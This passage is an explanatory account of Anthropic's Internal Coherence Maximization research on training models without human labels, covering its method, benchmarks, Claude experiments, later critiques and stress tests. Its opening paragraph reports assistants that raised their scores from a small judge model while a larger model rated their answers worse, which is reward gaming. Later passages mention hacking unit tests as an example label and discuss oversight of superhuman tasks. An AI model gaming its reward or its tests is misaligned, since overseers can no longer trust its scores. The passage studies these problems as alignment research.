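*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) offers contrary evidence. With 1.7B judges, assistants trained against a judge without reasoning earned higher and higher scores from it, while a much larger model rated their answers worse and worse. Assistants trained against a reasoning judge reached a higher peak in the larger model's ratings and declined less, but also got worse as training continued.

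## What did he work on at Anthropic with Jiaxin Wen?

Ankner's only known work from Anthropic is the June 2025 paper on Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which he wrote with Jiaxin Wen and eleven others. The revised version from January 2026 has a newer Claude model in the main experiment and a more modest result.

### Ankner's part in the project

Ankner was second author, which suggests that he contributed a lot, but Wen and colleagues did not say who did what. They mentioned that one co-author, whom they did not name, had reproduced the findings with separate code.

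Neither man has a known link to the Anthropic Fellows Program from that time, but Wen had one later. Wen, Qiu and colleagues state in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that they did part of the project under the program, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes it as a Fellows study. By August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) published *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Wen was at the University of California, Berkeley. Ankner is not an author of either of these papers by Wen, so they don't show what his own position was.

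Ankner's only known statements on alignment are the joint ones in the ICM paper and its blog post. He has given no known public explanation for joining Anthropic, and his Hugging Face profile lists no research interests.

### Training without outside labels

ICM is meant for tasks that people cannot reliably judge, where human labels would pass on human mistakes. Wen and colleagues assume that pretraining has already taught a base model a good deal about correct mathematics, truthfulness and helpfulness, so further training only has to get the model to use what it has learned. Doing this without labels from people or other models is called unsupervised elicitation.

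An earlier method of this kind, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), came from a 2022 paper by Collin Burns and others. Burns later co-authored the ICM paper. CCS searches the numbers a model computes internally while processing a statement for a pattern that takes opposite values when the statement is marked true and when it is marked false. But many patterns besides truth behave this way. ICM adds a stronger requirement, that all the labels in a dataset should help to predict one another.

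### Scoring a set of labels

ICM gives a score to a whole labelled dataset $D$, made up of inputs $x_i$ and labels $y_i$:

$$U(D) = \alpha P(D) - I(D), \qquad P(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big).$$

The program computes $P(D)$ by hiding one label at a time, putting all the other labelled examples in the base model's prompt, and adding up the log probabilities that the model gives to the hidden labels. $I(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms.

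The paper illustrates the idea with four statements, about lying, honesty, hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) and writing correct code. Suppose the labels approve of honesty and correct code and reject lying and hacking. Any three labels then make the fourth easy to guess. If the model gives each label a probability of 0.9 when it is hidden, $P(D)$ is about −0.4. If someone changed the label on hacking to approval, that label might get a probability of only 0.1, and the inconsistency might pull the other three down to 0.7, which would lower $P(D)$ to about −3.4.

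The reverse set of labels, in favour of lying and hacking, would also be consistent. But pretraining text mostly uses words like "true" and "good" for things that are true and good, which should favour the ordinary labels.

A worse problem is that labels are very easy to predict when they are all the same. The contradiction count is meant to prevent this. Two solutions to a math problem cannot both be right if their final answers differ, and "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. Without such rules, the search nearly always gave every example the same label on one of the three main benchmarks.

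### The search

Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

1. Choose a few examples, typically eight, and label them at random.
2. Choose another example and give it the label that the base model finds most likely, given the labels so far. The example may already have a label, which lets the program correct earlier mistakes.
3. Repair contradictions. For two labels that clash, try every consistent combination and keep the one with the highest score, provided that it improves on the current score.
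4. Compare the new score with the old one and call the difference $\Delta$. If the score went up, keep the change. If it went down, keep the change anyway with probability $\exp(\Delta/T)$.
5. Lower the "temperature" $T$ and return to step 2.

Accepting some bad changes early on keeps the search from getting stuck on the first passable set of labels. With the paper's settings, $T$ starts at 10 and falls to about 1.3 by the thousandth step. A change that lowers the score by 5 therefore has a 61% chance of being accepted at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth.

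The repairs are necessary because the score alone penalizes contradictions only slightly. At $\alpha = 50$, where Wen and colleagues started, a contradictory pair lowers the score only as much as a 4% drop in the probability of a single label. Making repairs before comparing scores also helps the program keep a correct new label that contradicts several wrong old ones, since it can change the old ones first.

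Starting with a few randomly labeled examples did little harm. Even when all of these initial labels were deliberately wrong, accuracy on one benchmark fell only moderately, because later steps corrected them. With no examples, the base model barely understood the task and was close to guessing. When the team gave every example a random label at the outset, the search often got stuck.

### Results on benchmarks

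The main tests used Meta's Llama 3.1 base models and about 2,000 to 2,600 training examples per task. The task was to judge whether a solution to a school math problem is correct (GSM8K), whether an answer repeats a common misconception (TruthfulQA), or which of two replies is more helpful and harmless (Alpaca). The team fine-tuned the base model on ICM's labels and compared it with the same model fine-tuned on golden labels (those treated as correct in the benchmark) or on labels from human annotators. The table gives accuracy in percent.

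| Task | Model size | CCS | ICM | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 8 billion | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 (golden) |
| TruthfulQA | 70 billion | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 (golden) |
| Alpaca | 70 billion | 53.0 | 68.0 | 65.5 (human) |

ICM came within about a point of golden labels on two tasks and beat human labels on the third, Alpaca. The human labels were not a very strong baseline, because only one annotator labeled each training example, while the test labels came from a majority vote among four.

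Wen and colleagues were suspicious of results so close to those from training on the real labels, so they reran the experiments from a file with the labels removed to make sure that none had leaked in. They also tested whether any labels of similar accuracy would have done as well, by flipping some of the real labels at random until the set was exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models did clearly worse with the flipped labels than with ICM's. ICM's errors may do less damage because, unlike random errors, they fit the model's own concept of the task.

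To test ICM on a task that models do better than people, the team used pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which the man had written. They chose this task to study a hidden ability, not to improve it. Five human annotators were right about 60% of the time. ICM reached about 80%, the same as golden labels.

ICM fails when the model would not naturally apply the desired concept. Wen and colleagues built a set of poem pairs in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. They told the model only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Labels based on rhyme or imagery could also predict one another well, and nothing in the data showed that mentioning the sun was the criterion.

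### Training Claude without human labels

In the June 2025 version, the team used ICM to train a chatbot. They took nearly 400,000 preference pairs from the data used for the public Claude 3.5 Haiku and ignored the human labels. They labelled 6,000 pairs with ICM, trained a first reward model on those, used it to label the rest, and trained a final reward model on the full set. The final model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, the benchmark also used for CLoud, against 72.2% for a reward model trained on the human labels.

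The team then used each reward model to train an assistant from the Claude 3.5 Haiku base model. The assistant trained without human labels beat the human-supervised one in 60% of head-to-head comparisons. Both were far behind the public Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer and beat the human-supervised assistant 92% of the time. The reward model used to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged these comparisons, so the 60% is based on another Anthropic model's ratings, not on users' preferences.

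The January 2026 version uses a stronger model, but its result is less striking. An assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet and trained without human labels matched its human-supervised counterpart on average. It was better at chat and safety but worse at math and code.

The revised paper also describes a version of ICM for examples too long to all fit in one prompt. This version splits the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one, and uses that model to relabel the part left out. When labels conflict, it keeps the one with the highest confidence and changes the others to match.

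Further tests in the revision help explain why the advantage disappeared. Wen and colleagues compared reward models trained on 5,000 pairs with either ICM's labels or high-quality human labels. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM was slightly better. For Claude 4 Sonnet, the human labels were better on average, and most of the difference came from two hard test sets, one in math, where the reward model trained on human labels was right 66% of the time and most others were close to guessing. The stronger model could evidently learn something new from good labels, but ICM can only draw on what a model has already learned.

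ICM did much better when human labels were scarce. With 5,000 unlabelled pairs, it beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% for Claude 4 Sonnet. This comparison is more relevant to tasks that few people can judge. Wen and colleagues expect ICM to beat human labels again once models are broadly better than people at the tasks, but no experiment on Claude 4 Sonnet could test that.

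ICM still needs people to describe the task, for instance by writing principles for the assistant to follow, and then to check that the model has interpreted them as intended. In their blog post, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the method gives limited control over how the resulting model behaves.

### Could something simpler work as well?

Wen and colleagues also posted the work on LessWrong, an online forum where many alignment researchers discuss their research. One commenter, who was supervising follow-up experiments, first called the work very exciting but later added a note doubting that mutual predictability was responsible for the results.

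In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues published the experiments behind such doubts in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. They tested ICM's components separately, without directly optimising how well the labels predict one another. Putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53–93% of the gap between a base model with no examples and one with many golden examples. The random labels carried no information, but the examples still showed the model what kind of question it had to answer and in what format.

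Their best simple method used the model's answers from one round as examples in the next and corrected contradictions between rounds. It closed 83–100% of the gap in prompting and 91–99% in fine-tuning. The rounds may have indirectly made the labels more mutually predictable, because earlier labels influenced each new one. Still, most of ICM's benefit on these benchmarks did not require its elaborate search.

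Shrivastava and colleagues also found that the original prompts ended with a stray space. Llama models usually treat a space as the start of the next word, so a space at the end of a prompt led them to predict a number instead of "True" or "False". Removing it improved results a little when the prompt had no examples, and more when it had randomly labelled ones. In their tests, the base model scored about 75% on the blog-post task with no examples, compared with about 65% in Wen's. Golden labels raised the score only to about 78%, so there was little hidden ability left for ICM to bring out.

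The TruthfulQA result has a more serious flaw. ICM's rule for contradictions on this benchmark used the golden labels to decide which answers had to share a label. One question asks for the biggest European city that is not a seat of national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome and Moscow. The rule forced all the wrong answers to get the same label, so a model that was sure London was wrong would also get the others right. This makes 90.9% the least reliable of the three main scores. The simple methods used the same rule, so it may have inflated their results too.

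ICM itself was harder to reproduce. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code, the accuracy of its Alpaca labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished 256 examples. Wen's team confirmed that the settings matched the paper's, and other researchers reported similar trouble. Stopping the search at peak accuracy would not be a fair solution, because finding the peak requires the correct labels.

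ICM was also slow. Each time it considers a label, it recomputes the probability of every label already in the set, so the work grows with the square of the number of examples. For 256 examples, that takes at least 33,000 runs of the model, which took hours on four high-end chips. The June 2025 paper listed two to four runs per example. The revised version gives the same figures but calls them iterations, each of which can involve hundreds of runs.

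Increasing the number of training examples from 2,000 to about 30,000 raised accuracy with golden labels by roughly another 10 points, while the simple methods mostly stayed level or collapsed. Shrivastava and colleagues did not try ICM at that size. The pattern resembles the Claude 4 Sonnet results, where many good labels also taught the model something it could not produce on its own.

### Tests under realistic conditions

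*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theory of when such methods should work. It treats the base model as a source of expectations about which sets of answers are likely, and ICM as one of several ways to find a set that fits them. Under its main theorem, self-improvement succeeds when these expectations are close to the process that produced the data. This fits the poem experiment, where the model's expectations were not close to that process.

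A model's strong predictions may be about the wrong thing. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test for this in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They did not run ICM, but they included a method that takes less compute, reusing a model's answers as examples, along with CCS and several others.

In one test, they added a line to math problems saying that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The accuracy of most methods dropped by more than 10 points. In another, they asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly every method's labels followed the speaker's political leaning more closely than the facts, even though the prompt clearly asked for factual correctness.

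Real data is also often lopsided. Someone looking for malicious computer commands will have mostly harmless ones to learn from. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no unsupervised method scored above 0.75 at ranking safe commands above malicious ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A method trained on labelled examples of a much easier task reached 0.87 with the larger Llama model, but only 0.67 with the smaller one.

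Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with opinions on political questions that have no correct answer. They hoped the methods would be confident about the math and unsure about the opinions, but the methods were about equally confident about both. The researchers report that the method closest to ICM marked every politically liberal answer as correct.

These tests simulate the cases where people would most want to use unsupervised elicitation. In a real case, there would be no correct labels to reveal the failure. In a reply below the LessWrong copy of the post by Shrivastava and colleagues, someone who appears to be one of its authors set a fairly modest standard for success. They wrote that a technique that solved 90% of the problem across realistic stress tests, including new ones built by other people, would be worth using where a 90% solution helps.

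In a LessWrong comment, Wen argued that a critic was confusing elicitation with scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI on work that people cannot judge. Wen also argued that elicitation methods "definitely have the potential" to work on superhuman tasks.

Wen's own later project gives mixed support. The researchers tried to train a strong model using labels from a much weaker one. They tuned four existing methods by hand, including a simple form of unsupervised elicitation. On a set of chat preferences designed to be hard to game, the best of the four closed only 23% of the gap between the weak model and a strong model trained on correct labels. A team of Claude agents then found methods that closed up to 97%. One method, which closed 93%, combined the weak labels with CCS and rewarded the strong model for answering consistently when the two replies were swapped. But when the researchers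 tried another of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production data, it gained half a point, which was within the margin of error.
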